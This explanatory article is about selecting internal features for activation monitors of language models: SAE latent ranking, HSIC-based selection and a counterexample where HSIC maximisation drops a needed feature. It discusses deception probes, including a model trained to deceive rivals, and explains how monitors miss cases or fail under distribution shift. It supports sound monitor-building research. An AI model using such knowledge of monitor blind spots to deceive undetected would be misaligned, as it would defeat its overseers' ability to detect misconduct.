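# Whether choosing internal features by their dependence on a label can miss the features that drive a model's behaviour

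## What it means to choose internal features for a monitor

As a large language model processes text, each layer of its network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Activations can carry information that never appears in the model's answer. Some developers therefore use a monitor, a system that reads the activations while the model works and raises a flag when they resemble those of, say, a deceptive answer or a request for help with a cyberattack.

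A monitor needs specific internal features to watch, meaning directions in the space of activations that each seem to carry one piece of information. A large model may have millions of them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the choice of what to watch among the open difficulties of this kind of monitoring. The usual approach is to take a label, such as "deceptive", and keep the features that depend on it most strongly. This is a sensible place to start, but it may leave out the features that drive the model's behaviour.

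Monitors of this sort are already in use. Google DeepMind has put one for cyber misuse into user-facing versions of its model Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes another at the Japanese firm Rakuten that detects personal data. These monitors are attractive largely because they need very little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) matched the performance of medium-sized language models acting as monitors, using about a millionth of the computation.

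### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Most monitors read the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. A monitor reads a feature by computing the inner product w·h, where w is the feature's direction and h is the activation at one layer and one token. The result is large when h points in the direction of w.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where b is a constant, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the scores fit a set of labelled examples as closely as possible. The learned w is a candidate feature because it is a direction found using the labels.

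A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its directions without any label. It is a second network whose encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, one per latent, each multiplied by its latent's value. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately, with a penalty for having many latents active at once. The SAE that Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* had about 512,000 latents, of which 64 were active on a given token. A person or another language model can then look at the texts on which a latent is active and describe what it seems to stand for.

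Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. For this question, it is more useful to apply the word to any direction or single SAE latent that people take to carry one piece of information, whether or not the model uses it. The stricter definition makes a causal effect part of what "feature" means, but whether a direction or latent has that effect must be tested by experiment.

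### Building the monitor

To build a monitor, a developer runs labelled texts through the model and stores the activations. Kramár and colleagues fitted probes to middle-layer activations from texts labelled as cyberattacks or harmless. They then used separate validation data to set a score threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. A score above the threshold triggers a safeguard, and borderline scores can go to a slower check. Sending 8 per cent of cases to a full language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

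The operator of a live monitor must also choose where in the model it reads. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library in which the operator specifies a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the user's prompt. The probe at that location returns a decision to continue, flag or abort, and can do so before the model has produced a word.

A probe on raw activations weighs every coordinate at once, so the choice of features happens inside the training. With an SAE the choice is a separate step. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give every latent i the score

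dᵢ = | average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples |

where zᵢ is the latent's value on an example. They keep the k latents with the highest scores and train a linear probe on those alone. Tillman and Mossing used the same ranking and found that keeping about 1,000 worked well, which is roughly one latent in 500. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes the procedure too, and makes explicit that the selection happens once, on the training data, and holds for every later text.

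The ranking scores each latent separately, and the probe then weights the selected latents together. The probe can correct for a badly chosen latent by giving it a weight near zero, but it cannot recover one that the ranking excluded.

The score also has a known technical weakness. Latents fire on different scales, so one with large values and a mediocre relation to the label can outrank one with small values that tracks the label closely. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They kept 1,024 latents and used the simple score because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that rescaling helped only when fewer than 32 were kept. There are better scores, such as HSIC, which also detects nonlinear dependence. But even a better score measures only how strongly a feature depends on the label, which is just one of the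 things a builder might want to know.

### Three questions about one feature

For example, someone might check a kettle 200 times, each time recording whether its indicator lamp is lit, whether current is flowing through the heating element, and whether the water is low. The label is whether the kettle boils within three minutes. In all 200 checks, the lamp is lit exactly when current is flowing.

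| Lamp and current | Water | Glances | Of these, kettle boils |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | low | 10 | 10 |
| on | full | 10 | 0 |
| off | low | 90 | 0 |
| off | full | 90 | 0 |

Marginal dependence is the relation between one feature, taken alone, and the label. The lamp is lit at all 10 glances that precede boiling and at 10 of the other 190, so its difference in averages is 0.95. The current has the same score. Low water scores 0.53, because the water is also low at 90 of the other 190 glances. A builder who has room for two features and chooses them by this score keeps the lamp and the current.

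That pair makes a poor monitor because it gives the same score to all 20 glances with the current on, and only half of them lead to boiling. Using the water level instead of the lamp would make every prediction correct. The ranking did not measure conditional dependence, which is whether a feature still helps to predict the label once other features are known. Once the builder knows whether the current is on, the lamp adds nothing, but the water level determines whether the water will boil. A feature's usefulness always depends on which other features are already included. For example, a note on the lid reading "filled to the brim" would help only someone who could not see the water.

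Neither kind of dependence shows what makes the kettle boil, and finding that out requires an intervention. The water still boils if someone unscrews the bulb, but not if they cut the current. A full kettle boils in time if they pour out some of the water. Current and water level are therefore causal drivers, and the lamp is a correlate. The 200 glances could not have separated the lamp from the current, because the two were always on or off together.

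A feature is a causal driver if changing its value changes the model's output. In a language model, this can be tested by ablation, which removes the feature's contribution from an activation before the model continues its computation, or by steering, which adds to the feature or amplifies it. Predicting a label well is weak evidence that a feature is a causal driver, because an activation can hold information that later layers never use.

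Duplicates like the lamp and the current seem to be common inside models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe for deceptive arguments, projected its direction out of the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and kept repeating these steps. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. Any of these could do well on a marginal ranking, so a short list might fill up with near-copies. The count doesn't show how many of the directions the model uses.

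Correlates can still be useful in a monitor. As long as the bulb works, a monitor that reads the lamp and the water level is as good as one that reads the current and the water level. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that a mere correlate may sometimes be acceptable if the correlation holds on the data the probe will be used on. They add that accidental correlations are a considerable risk because activations have so many dimensions.

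### The choice of label

All three answers change with the label, even if the kettle stays the same. Suppose the builder of the kettle monitor wants to know only whether somebody has switched the kettle on. The lamp is now a perfect feature. The water is low at half the glances whether the current is on or off, so the water level's score falls from 0.53 to zero.

Some labels for language models describe the text, and others record what the model did. McKenzie and colleagues used the first kind to look for "high-stakes" interactions, where the text suggests that significant harm might follow, and Tyagi and Heimersheim used it to look for spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim also used the second kind to probe for dishonesty, with a benchmark in which the model first answers a neutral question, to establish what answer it gives, and is then pressured to answer falsely. Tillman and Mossing used both kinds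 on one model, with 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for content such as harassment and violence, and a set of factual questions labelled by whether the model's own answer was correct.

A feature that responds to harassing language will score well against the experts' labels whether the model goes along with the harassment or refuses. A builder who wants to detect when the model complies could therefore choose the wrong features by relying on those labels, and could not tell this from accuracy on the labelled passages.

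Labels can also coincide only because of how someone collected the data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival, using a code letter for each value. Every trial then has four possible labels: the true bit, the answer the rules prescribe, the letter that stands for that answer, and the answer the model actually gives. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal with allies and always opposite with rivals. A "truth probe" fitted only to ally trials is therefore also a "prescribed answer probe", and adding more ally trials cannot show which name is right.

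Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test model was a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, and it did so on every test trial. At its final layer, the probe fitted to ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, which means it ranked almost every pair of examples in the wrong order. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

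The comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled deceptions. It may also be detecting a retained copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. The ambiguity doesn't always lead to reversal either. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.815 and 0.969. But the underlying point is logical and doesn't depend on this game. When two labels agree on all the data used for fitting, ranking features by their dependence on either label gives the same order.

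### What a missed feature can cost

The most direct consequence is missed cases, which the monitor can reduce only by raising more false alarms. The kettle monitor that reads only lamp and current can flag all 20 glances with the current on, half of them wrongly, or raise its threshold and miss every boiling. No threshold does better, because lamp and current don't distinguish the two groups. Real monitors must keep false alarms rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim report how many positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of negatives, and even that rate would mean 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations.

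A loss of calibration can be harder to notice. A monitor is well calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 50 per cent, about half turn out positive. The lamp-and-current monitor is well calibrated on the original 200 glances. If the household then starts filling the kettle to the brim, the monitor's 50 per cent becomes far too high, and neither of the features it reads will reflect the change.

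That is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it is later used on. Kantamneni and colleagues tested shift on eight of their 113 classification tasks, and probes on selected SAE latents often generalised worse than ordinary linear probes on raw activations. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the shifted test changed the language. One of the eight latents with the largest difference in averages seemed to respond to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUROC on the shifted data by a modest 0.024. Goodfire reports the opposite overall pattern in its Rakuten work, where SAE probes generalised best from synthetic to real data. Goodfire is a vendor describing its own product, but the disagreement suggests that the result depends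 a good deal on the task.

Features with a causal role in a behaviour may predict it better on unfamiliar data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks such as symbol manipulation and knowledge retrieval. On unfamiliar data, methods built on causal features beat methods that ignored causation. Failures under shift can also have causes other than the choice of features. Kramár and colleagues traced much of their trouble with long inputs to how a probe combines its scores across tokens. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long harmless text, and a different way of combining the scores helped.

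A missed feature can also leave people with a wrong account of why a model acted, even when the monitor's flags are accurate. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE latents most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer, although a latent with a harmless-looking description could have been contributing to it. They recommend that a team report which part of the model it examined and limit any claim of absence to that part. Jayabahu's backwards probe could lead to a different mistake, because its score of 0.006 looks like evidence that the model had hidden or discarded the truth, even though another probe could read the bit perfectly from the same activations.

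## How feature selection by HSIC works

Ranking SAE latents by the difference in their average values between two groups of texts can overlook a latent that is strongly related to the label. Suppose a latent has values of 0 and 2 on two deceptive texts, and 1 on each of two honest texts. Both groups average 1, so the latent scores zero, even though its value separates the groups perfectly. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, can detect such relationships.

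### From similarity to dependence

HSIC compares pairs of examples. For this it needs a kernel, a function that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. The linear kernel is just the product x·x′. Not every measure of similarity qualifies. For any points x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j must not be negative. This condition ensures that the kernel is an inner product between transformed versions of the two points, φ(x) and φ(x′). The transformed version may be an infinitely long list of numbers, but nobody has to compute it, because the kernel gives the inner product directly.

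Let k compare feature values and l compare labels, and draw two examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), independently of each other. Then

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)] − 2 E[a(x) b(y)],

where E is the average over all draws, a(x) is the average similarity of x to a random feature value, and b(y) is the average similarity of y to a random label. The first term is large when examples with similar feature values also tend to have similar labels. The other two correct for similarity that has nothing to do with a relation between feature and label. If the two are independent, the first term and E[a(x) b(y)] both equal the product E[k] E[l], so the formula adds that product twice and subtracts it twice, leaving zero.

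To estimate HSIC from n labelled examples, one puts all the feature similarities in an n × n table K and all the label similarities in a second table L, and computes

tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)², with H = I − 11ᵀ/n,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a table by H on both sides centres it, so that every row and column averages zero. The trace, tr, then multiplies each entry of one centred table by the matching entry of the other and adds up the results.

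The four texts above have label 1 if deceptive and 0 if honest. With a linear kernel on the labels and a Gaussian kernel with 2σ² = 1 on the latent, the HSIC estimate is 0.086. If the kernel on the latent is linear instead, the estimate is exactly zero.

This estimate has a small bias, which shrinks as n grows. In *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) derive an unbiased version that leaves out each example's similarity to itself. They also prove a bound on the error that falls in proportion to 1/√n. The bound is loose, since at 95 per cent confidence and with 10,000 examples it still allows an error of 0.15, more than the whole value in the four-text example. The stronger practical argument for HSIC is that it needs only the two tables, whereas mutual information, an older measure of dependence, requires estimating probability densities,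 which is difficult for many continuous variables at once.

### Characteristic kernels

The linear kernel failed on the four texts because it detects only covariance. *Beyond Trees* (2018) explains that two variables can have zero covariance without being independent. But if the covariance of s(Z) and t(W) is zero for all bounded continuous functions s and t, then Z and W are independent. A suitable kernel checks all these functions in one calculation.

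Such a kernel is called characteristic, meaning that different probability distributions always have different averages of φ. HSIC is the squared distance between the average for the actual joint distribution of feature and label and the average for the distribution they would have if they were independent. With characteristic kernels, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same, which means the feature and label are independent. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel isn't, because its φ(x) is x itself and many different distributions have the same mean. The linear kernel is still enough for a label that is either 0 or 1, since the label's mean determines its whole distribution. So for a yes-or-no monitor, only the choice of kernel on the features matters.

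A positive HSIC is harder to interpret than zero because its size depends on the kernel. If σ is very large, the kernel gives nearly the same value for every pair of points, and HSIC shrinks towards zero even when the dependence is strong. Song and colleagues therefore rescale every feature to the same mean and variance before comparing scores.

### Searching for a set

The simplest procedure computes HSIC between each feature and the label and keeps the features with the highest scores. For an SAE with 512,000 latents, this takes 512,000 HSIC calculations. Like any marginal ranking, the procedure scores each feature separately.

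HSIC can also score a whole set of features, because a kernel can compare two lists of feature values just as it compares two single values. Song and colleagues define feature selection as finding the set of at most t features with the highest score. There are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose even 10 latents from 512,000, which is too many to check, so practical methods build the set in steps.

Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the set's HSIC most. Backward elimination, which Song and colleagues call BAHSIC, starts with all of them:

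1. For each remaining feature, compute the HSIC of the set without it.
2. Remove the features whose absence leaves HSIC highest. Song and colleagues remove 10 per cent of the set at a time.
3. Adjust the kernel width to the smaller set and repeat.

The features removed last rank highest. Cutting 512,000 latents to 1,000 this way would take about 60 rounds and five million HSIC calculations.

Song and colleagues prefer backward elimination because it assesses each feature alongside all the others, so it can find features that matter only in combination. To test it on real data, they selected five features on each of 21 two-class data sets, trained the same classifier on them, and combined each method's distances from the best result into one score, where lower is better. HSIC with backward elimination scored 11.2, HSIC with forward selection 14.8, ordinary correlation 19.7 and mutual information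 48.6. Backward elimination's lead over forward selection comes from one data set, covertype, where its error was 26.3 per cent against 37.9 for forward selection. Without covertype, forward selection would have scored 9.2 and come out ahead, so these results are weak evidence for preferring backward elimination. Both versions of HSIC still did well overall.

Liu and Ruan (2024), in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, study an idealised version of the same approach. They assume that the true distribution is known and that the search covers all subsets, with no limit on size. Any fault in the chosen set must then come from the criterion rather than from a small sample or a poor search. They also consider a continuous version, which multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight, maximises HSIC over the weights, and keeps the features with nonzero weights.

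### HSIC-Lasso

Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, use HSIC differently. Their method, HSIC-Lasso, tries to reconstruct the centred table of label similarities as a weighted sum of the centred tables for the individual features. It chooses weights αₖ ≥ 0 that minimise

½ Σₖⱼ αₖαⱼ HSIC(fₖ, fⱼ) − Σₖ αₖ HSIC(fₖ, y) + λ Σₖ αₖ,

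where fₖ is the k-th feature, y is the label and λ sets the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The middle term rewards features that depend on the label. The first penalises features that depend on one another, so near-copies have to share weight that each would otherwise earn in full. This is attractive for language models, where many directions seem to encode the same thing. The problem is also convex, so an optimiser can find the best weights without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

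On an image data set with 2,400 features, 50 features chosen by HSIC-Lasso gave an accuracy of 0.848, compared with 0.773 for forward selection by HSIC. The average correlation between the chosen features was 0.196 for HSIC-Lasso and 0.350 for forward selection. On two gene-expression data sets, HSIC-Lasso did only about as well as the methods it was compared with.

The naive version stores one n × n table per feature, or about 500 billion numbers for 512,000 latents and 1,000 texts. Yamada and colleagues reduce this storage roughly a thousandfold by looking up kernel values in a small precomputed list. The objective still measures a feature's relevance only by that feature's own HSIC with the label, so a feature whose own HSIC is zero always gets a weight of zero.

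### The usual SAE ranking is a form of HSIC

HSIC may seem remote from the way people choose SAE latents, but the common ranking by difference in averages is a special case of it. Take one latent x, a label y that is 0 or 1, and linear kernels for both. Because the two draws are independent, E[xx′yy′] = E[xy]², and the other terms simplify in the same way:

HSIC = E[xy]² + E[x]²E[y]² − 2 E[xy] E[x] E[y] = (E[xy] − E[x]E[y])².

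The expression in the last bracket is the covariance of x and y. Let p be the share of positive examples, and let m₁ and m₀ be the latent's averages over positive and negative examples. Then E[xy] = pm₁, E[y] = p and E[x] = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, which gives

HSIC = [p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)]².

Since p is the same for every latent, ranking by this quantity gives the same order as ranking by |m₁ − m₀|, the score that Kantamneni and colleagues used. In the kettle example p is 0.05, and the formula gives about 0.0020 for the lamp and 0.0006 for low water, so the lamp still ranks higher.

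With a linear kernel, the similarity of two lists is the sum of the similarities of their entries, so the HSIC of a set of latents is the sum of their separate scores. The k latents with the largest difference in averages therefore have the highest linear-kernel HSIC of any set of k latents. Forward selection and backward elimination would return the same latents, provided the builder does not rescale them during selection.

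If the builder first scales every latent to the same variance, the method ranks them by squared correlation. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses a similar method for models that process both images and text, choosing the latent most correlated with words for objects the model had hallucinated.

Adding a feature can never lower linear-kernel HSIC, because each feature's separate score is zero or more. Liu and Ruan's proof that maximising HSIC can drop a needed feature covers a family of kernels that includes the Gaussian but not the linear one. The proof therefore does not directly apply to the usual SAE ranking, which leaves features out because the builder keeps only k of them.

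### HSIC inside language models

Researchers have applied HSIC with nonlinear kernels to language models, but mostly to score whole activations. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it as a stand-in for mutual information. For a reasoning model solving a mathematics problem, they measured the dependence between its activation at each token it produced and its activation on the correct answer. The dependence was usually low and steady but jumped at 0.5 to 4.8 per cent of tokens, depending on the model. The activations at these peaks often decoded to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

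Preventing the models from producing these words sharply reduced their performance on mathematics problems, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. This is better evidence than dependence alone, because it involves an intervention. But the intervention was on the words, and blocking "Wait" also removes whatever reasoning would have followed it, so the result does not show that the features inside the high-scoring activations drive the answer.

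*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a hallucination detector based on HSIC. The detector takes up to 20 keywords each from the prompt and the answer, reads their activations at a middle layer, and flags the answer if the dependence between the two groups is low. Across six models and four question-answering data sets, its AUROC was on average about 29 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative that also needs only one answer from the model. But results varied a lot. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 0.58 with a small Llama model, while comparing the wording of several sampled answers scored 0.79. HSIC also needs paired observations, but the detector picks the two groups of keywords separately, and nothing obvious pairs a word of the prompt with a word of the answer. The score may work well as a heuristic without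 strictly measuring dependence.

Neither project uses HSIC to decide which features to watch. The closest published case seems to be *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which detects hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents. Its method takes each SAE latent's highest value over a text, ranks the latents by their mutual information with a hallucination label, and feeds the top ones to a model that adds up a separate curve for each. Mutual information, like HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, can detect nonlinear dependence, but this ranking scores each latent separately. A search of arXiv found no monitor that selects SAE latents by maximising HSIC with a nonlinear kernel, though a wider search might find one.

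### What maximisation guarantees

Liu and Ruan show that, with characteristic kernels, the set of features that maximises HSIC is non-empty and depends on the label, unless the full set of features is independent of the label. If the full set depends on the label, it has a positive HSIC, and the maximising set must score at least as high. The maximising set therefore can't be empty or independent of the label, because its HSIC would then be zero.

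The guarantee applies to the best of all subsets under the true distribution. It does not extend to forward selection, which considers features one at a time at its first step and so finds no dependence if the features depend on the label only jointly. Limiting the size of the set can also make the guarantee fail, because a set too small to hold all the jointly dependent features may show no dependence.

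Even where it holds, the guarantee is modest. In the kettle example the lamp alone would satisfy it, without the water level.

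## The counterexample in which maximising HSIC drops a needed feature

With a Gaussian kernel, adding a useful feature to a set can lower the set's HSIC. Liu and Ruan use this to prove that the set with the highest HSIC may lack a feature needed to predict the label, even when the search covers every subset and the data are unlimited. Their example has only two features that matter, and each predicts the label fairly well on its own.

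### The two theorems

A set S of features is sufficient for predicting a label Y if the remaining features would not improve the prediction. This means that E[Y | X_S] = E[Y | X], where X is the full list of features and X_S contains only those in S. For a yes-or-no label, the features in S then always give the same probability as the full list. A feature is "needed" here if it improves prediction, whether or not it is a causal driver.

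Theorem 1.1 applies to any two or more features and any pair of kernels, one for the features and one for the label, that meet two mild conditions. In every such case, there is a joint distribution of features and label for which every subset of features with the highest possible HSIC is insufficient.

Liu and Ruan's Theorem 1.2 extends this result to the continuous version, in which each feature has an adjustable weight βⱼ instead of being kept or dropped outright. Allowing small weights does not guarantee that a weaker feature is kept. For any limit on the overall size of the weights, there is a distribution in which a needed feature gets a weight of exactly zero. The limit can be on the sum of the absolute weights, the sum of their squares, the largest weight, or any similar measure.

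The condition on the feature kernel is that similarity depends only on z, the squared distance between two points, through a function of the form

φ(z) = ∫ e^(−tz) μ(dt),

where μ is a set of nonnegative weights, not all of them at t = 0. In other words, the kernel is a mixture of Gaussian kernels of different widths. This covers the Gaussian kernel itself and the Laplace kernel e^(−√z), but not the linear kernel. The label kernel can be almost anything that scores two equal labels as more similar than two different ones.

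### Two features with independent errors

In the distribution that Liu and Ruan construct, the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It could stand for deceptive and honest texts. Two features, X₁ and X₂, also take the values +1 and −1, which could stand for "on" and "off". Their relation to the label is

P(Xⱼ = 1 | Y) = ½(1 + DⱼY),

where Dⱼ is the strength of feature j. A feature with strength 0 is useless and one with strength 1 is perfect. Let D₁ = 0.8 and D₂ = 0.6, so that X₁ matches the label 90 per cent of the time and X₂ matches it 80 per cent of the time. The features are independent once the label is known, which means that X₂ is no more likely to be wrong when X₁ is wrong. That makes X₂ a helpful second opinion.

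For weights β₁ and β₂, the HSIC of the weighted features is a positive constant times

L = (φ(0) − φ(4β₁² + 4β₂²))(D₁² + D₂²) − (φ(4β₁²) − φ(4β₂²))(D₁² − D₂²).

The fours come from the distance between +1 and −1, which is 2 and has a square of 4. The constant depends on the label kernel, and for the product kernel yy′ it is ¼. Choosing a subset amounts to setting each weight to 1 or 0. If φ(0) = 1, the formula then reduces to

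HSIC(X₁) = ½D₁²(1 − φ(4)),

HSIC(X₁, X₂) = ¼(D₁² + D₂²)(1 − φ(8)).

With the Gaussian kernel φ(z) = e^(−z), the results are as follows.

| Features | HSIC | Accuracy of the best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.314 | 90% |
| X₂ | 0.177 | 80% |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.250 | 90% |

HSIC is highest for X₁ alone, so maximising it drops X₂. The same happens with the Laplace kernel, where HSIC is 0.277 for X₁ and 0.235 for the pair.

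*Markov Blanket Ranking using Kernel-based Conditional Dependence Measures* (2014) already warned that HSIC can have difficulty finding every variable needed to predict a target, because some may be only weakly associated with the target. In this counterexample, however, HSIC easily detects X₂'s dependence on the label, and maximising HSIC drops X₂ only because X₁ is present.

### Why a second feature lowers HSIC

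When the two labels are equally common and the label kernel is yy′, HSIC is half the difference between the average similarity of pairs of texts with the same label and the average similarity of pairs with different labels.

With X₁ alone, two texts with the same label have the same value of X₁ 82 per cent of the time, and their average similarity is about 0.82. For texts with different labels, the average similarity is 0.20. The unrounded averages differ by about 0.63, and half of that difference is the 0.314 in the table.

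A Gaussian kernel multiplies similarities across features, so once X₂ joins the set, two texts count as similar only if they agree on both features. Because X₂ is noisier, it differs in 32 per cent of pairs with the same label, and the average similarity of these same-label pairs falls from 0.82 to 0.56. X₂ also lowers the average for pairs with different labels, as it should, but that average was already low and falls only from 0.20 to 0.06. The first average falls by more than the second, so the difference between them shrinks to 0.50.

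Adding X₂ makes the two groups easier to tell apart when measured by the ratio of their average similarities. Pairs with the same label go from about 4 times as similar as other pairs to almost 9 times. HSIC doesn't reflect this because it depends on the difference between the averages. A linear kernel avoids the problem because it adds the similarities from each feature.

The proof of Theorem 1.1 turns this into a general argument. L always increases with β₁, so X₁ belongs to every best set. Once X₁ is in the set, removing X₂ raises L if

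φ(4)/φ(0) < (D₁² − D₂²)/(D₁² + D₂²).

The left side is below 1 for every kernel in the family, and the right side approaches 1 as D₂ becomes small compared with D₁. So for every kernel there are strengths that make the search drop X₂, even though X₂ carries information about the label. In the example above, the left side is 0.018 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.135 for the Laplace kernel, and the right side is 0.28. Liu and Ruan extend the counterexample to more than two features by adding features that are always zero, which don't change the distances.

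### What a monitor loses without the second feature

If X₁ is on, the probability that the text is deceptive is 0.90. It rises to 0.97 if X₂ is also on and falls to 0.69 if X₂ is off, so "deceptive" remains the more likely label either way. When X₁ is off, the other label is more likely whether X₂ is on or off. X₂ therefore never changes the best guess, and the accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

Dropping the needed feature makes the monitor's probabilities less accurate. A monitor that reads only X₁ gives a score of 90 per cent to every text on which X₁ is on. That score is right on average, but too low for about three quarters of these texts and much too high for the rest.

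When false alarms must be rare, two monitors with equal accuracy can differ by a factor of four in how much deception they catch. Suppose a monitor may wrongly flag at most 2 per cent of honest texts. Both features are on together in exactly 2 per cent of honest texts and 72 per cent of deceptive ones, so a monitor that flags a text when both are on catches 72 per cent of deception. X₁ is on in 10 per cent of honest texts and 90 per cent of deceptive ones, so a monitor that reads only X₁ would have to flag a random fifth of the texts where X₁ is on to stay within the limit, and would catch only 18 per cent of deception.

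Unlike HSIC, mutual information with the label is higher in this example for X₁ and X₂ together (0.64 bits) than for X₁ alone (0.53 bits). Adding a feature never lowers mutual information, so dropping X₂ can't improve the score in a search without a size limit, and HSIC's fault is therefore not common to all measures of dependence.

### How the kernel width decides the outcome

The theorems show that, for a given kernel, there is a distribution on which it fails. They do not show that a single distribution makes every kernel fail, and in the two-feature example a wider Gaussian kernel keeps both features.

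Liu and Ruan give a sufficient condition for dropping X₂ that applies to their whole family of kernels. For a Gaussian kernel φ(z) = e^(−gz), where a smaller g means a wider kernel, their formula yields an exact rule. The pair has a higher HSIC than X₁ alone if

(D₁² + D₂²)(1 − e^(−8g)) > 2D₁²(1 − e^(−4g)).

The factor 1 − e^(−8g) equals (1 − e^(−4g))(1 + e^(−4g)), so dividing both sides by 1 − e^(−4g) leaves

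(D₁² + D₂²)(1 + e^(−4g)) > 2D₁².

Collecting the terms in D₁² and D₂² gives

(D₂/D₁)² > (1 − e^(−4g))/(1 + e^(−4g)) = tanh(2g).

The function tanh(2g) rises from 0 towards 1 as g grows. The search therefore keeps almost any second feature when the kernel is very wide (small g), but only one about as strong as the first when the kernel is very narrow (large g). With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, the left side is 0.5625, and the search keeps both features if g is below about 0.318. In the usual Gaussian kernel notation, this means a width σ above about 1.25 for features whose two values are 2 apart.

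| g | HSIC of X₁ | HSIC of both | Smallest D₂/D₁ that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314 | 0.250 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.245 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.202 | 0.216 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.138 | 0.44 |

At g = 1, X₂ would need a strength of at least 0.786 to survive beside X₁ at 0.8.

A builder who doesn't know the strengths cannot use the rule to pick a width. Picking the width that gives the highest HSIC doesn't help either. As g grows, the HSIC of X₁ alone approaches 0.32 and that of the pair approaches only 0.25, so a joint search over widths and subsets would choose a narrow kernel and drop X₂. An extremely wide kernel also has a drawback, because e^(−gz) is then almost a straight line in z over the range of the data, and HSIC depends mainly on covariance, much as it does with a linear kernel.

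### One strong feature and ten weaker ones

With more features, the selection can also reduce accuracy. Suppose one feature still has strength 0.8 but ten now have strength 0.6, and all are independent of one another given the label. The kernel is again e^(−z).

Because the kernel multiplies similarities, each feature contributes one factor to the average for pairs with the same label and another to the average for pairs with different labels. These factors are 0.823 and 0.195 for the strong feature, and 0.686 and 0.332 for each weaker one. The HSIC of the strong feature with n of the weaker ones is therefore

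½(0.823 × 0.686ⁿ − 0.195 × 0.332ⁿ).

This is 0.314 for n = 0, 0.250 for n = 1 and 0.183 for n = 2, and it keeps falling to about 0.009 for all eleven features. Sets without the strong feature score at most 0.180. The search again keeps only the strong feature, which gives an accuracy of 90 per cent. The best prediction from all eleven features would be right 99 per cent of the time, and the best from the ten discarded features alone would be right 98 per cent of the time.

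The problem can also occur when all the features are equally strong. With only three features, each of strength 0.6, HSIC is 0.177 for one of them, 0.180 for two and 0.143 for all three. The search therefore keeps two and drops the third, although all three are equally informative.

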